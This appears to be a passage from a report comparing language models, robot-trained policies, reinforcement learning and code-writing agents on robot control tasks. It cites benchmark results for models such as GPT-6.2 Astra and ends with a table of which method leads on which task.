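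The visuomotor version cost about $5 per attempt and needed adjustments for Astra's delays. Toloka, which published the trial, sells datasets and ranks AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### The humanoid test

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

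GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every attempt at the navigation task. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. The models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

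The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to control the robot, so they did not have to compute 29 joint positions at every moment. The perfect walking scores probably reflect the software beneath the models more than the models' own abilities. In July, Berman and colleagues had found that models made progress with the same humanoid only when a pretrained policy handled the balance. It would be surprising if every model, including the weaker ones, had learned to balance it by November.

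GPT-6.2 Astra has improved on physical robots too. The robotics company XDOF tested it on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time on average, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 valid attempts.

Language models now hold the first two places in Playground's rating, ahead of every model built for robots, but their speed and cost have improved less. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with physical robots, the best language model completed one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and about $115 per completed task. These totals evidently include failed attempts, because Playground expects them to fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if nine in ten succeed, so a single attempt already takes about 3 minutes. Playground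 sells evaluations of robot models, and its projection assumes that progress since September continues for a year.

### Models trained on robot data

The first vision-language-action model, RT-2, began as a language model that could process images. Google researchers trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the gripper's position and rotation. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

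Later designs reduce the delay by producing a series of actions at once or by dividing the work between two networks. The version of π0.5 in the RoboDojo tests proposed 50 steps at a time. In a system called Helix, a slow vision-language model passes a summary of the situation to a smaller policy that issues 200 commands a second, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026).

These models do best on work that resembles their training data. On RoboColiseum's general manipulation tasks, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, a specialised policy called Paimon did better than all four general-purpose models. The general-purpose models did better than Paimon at following instructions and spatial understanding. In one test, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and it lifted the pot properly once the prompt mentioned the handles.

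Having a language model supervise a vision-language-action model can help or hurt. In Berman and colleagues' tests on familiar tasks, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct did better alone than with any language model supervising it. Claude Mythos Preview in particular replaced MolmoAct's movements too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed on its own, it sometimes succeeded with the strongest supervisors.

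By September the results were better, though with a different policy and different tasks. The Galbot Team tested ten tasks with simulated human-like hands, again on a scale from 0 to 100. Astra alone averaged 16.6, π0.5 alone 44.2, and the combination 61.6. Astra changed only about 12% of the movements, for example by redirecting a hand towards an object it had dropped. But reviewing uses many tokens (pieces of text or image) even when Astra changes little. In the RoboDojo tests, the combination used about 12.5 million tokens per attempt, and Astra alone about 22.6 million.

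*VICTR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a small trial on a physical two-armed robot. Astra planned one to three seconds of movement at a time, and robot-specific policies were still better at physical execution.

### Walking and turning objects in the hand

Reinforcement learning remains well ahead where the robot has to react many times a second. Figure trained a walking policy on thousands of simulated humanoids with varied physical properties, collecting years of practice in a few hours. On the real robots, a torque loop that runs about a thousand times a second corrects for errors in the simulated motors. Ten robots walked using the same network without individual tuning. Figure reported these results itself and gave no failure rates.

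The policy still needed a reward function. Figure rewarded it for imitating recordings of human walking and added terms for speed, power use and resistance to pushes. A language model could have written such a reward without controlling the motors itself, as GPT-4 did for DrEureka's robot dog.

The Galbot Team had Astra plan a simulated humanoid's movements in detail, while a trained controller followed the plan. Over five attempts at one obstacle course, the robot became more stable and got further but never reached the goal. Astra also did worse than task-specific reinforcement learning at turning objects in a robot hand, because it struggled to coordinate the fingers. When 机器之心's sources connected Astra directly to a walking robot dog at 50 control steps a second, the robot lasted five seconds.

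For navigation, in contrast, the model can decide where to go and leave the walking to another program. Astra followed route instructions in 92% of 50 simulated episodes and outperformed the other navigation policies the Galbot Team tested.

### Agents that write control code

A language model can also avoid the delay by writing a controller and letting it run at full speed. In the VICTR trial, for instance, Astra wrote a program that sent the arms 30 position targets a second and enforced safety stops. Astra then only had to supply the next short movement.

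Berman and colleagues had several models write Python controllers for a simulated robot dog. The best kept it balanced for nearly all of the two-second test. They also let models train their own policies, including writing the reward function. On simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse this way than by writing a controller. Training requires a good reward, a suitable network and sensible settings, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the policy. The exception was a pinball-like game with two flippers, where GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy but did relatively poorly with other methods.

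Some newer agents repair their programs, save the ones that work, and try several programs so they can develop the best one further. In their survey, Jena and colleagues found very few systems that do all three, among them ASPIRE and ENPIRE, both tested on physical robots. CaP-X, tested in simulation, also learns from its own experience. With the possible exception of Gemini Robotics, the vision-language-action models in the survey's comparison do not learn from their own experience, because their weights stay fixed after training.

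Code-writing agents are especially quick at getting an unfamiliar robot to work. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a robot dog and carried out a series of tasks without help. On the tasks that human teams had completed the year before, it was about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The teams were Anthropic employees without robotics expertise, so the result does not show how the model compares with a roboticist.

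When an agent writes a good controller, the language model does the engineer's work, but a conventional method still moves the robot. The controller can run on the robot itself. Astra is far too large to run on board, and Williams notes that a robot depending on it would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that established robotic systems may be more reliable, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone.

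### Which method leads on which task

The table covers results up to late November 2026. "Language model" here means a model that chooses movements or writes code during the task, while a conventional controller moves the joints.

| Kind of task | Leading method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing and walking | Reinforcement learning with a fast joint controller | Figure ran one policy on ten humanoids; Astra failed all five attempts at an obstacle course in the Galbot Team's simulation |
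| Turning an object within a robot hand | Reinforcement learning | Simulation by the Galbot Team, four tasks with five starting positions each |
| Grasping and placing with human-like hands | Robot-trained policy with corrections from a language model | Simulation by the Galbot Team, 50 attempts per method |
| Two-armed work with difficult contact | Robot-trained policy, alone or with a language model | RoboDojo scores from the Galbot Team, five attempts per task for Astra |
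| Picking up a named object and placing it | Language model | 49 of 50 attempts in simulation (Galbot Team); 18 of 20 on a physical robot, against a quickly written program (Toropov) |
| Sorting by instruction or working out an answer first | Language model | RoboDojo scores from the Galbot Team; Artificial Analysis tested only language models |
| Fitting parts together precisely | No clear leader | 2 of 20 for Astra with a physical puzzle piece (机器之心); 10 of 10 for GPT-6.2 Astra at a simulated conveyor (Artificial Analysis) |
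| Loading a dishwasher or washing machine with a humanoid | No language model is reliable; no other method tested | 5 dishes and no laundry loaded in simulation (Artificial Analysis) |
| Getting an unfamiliar robot to work | Agent that writes code | One model against teams of non-experts (Ilie and colleagues) |
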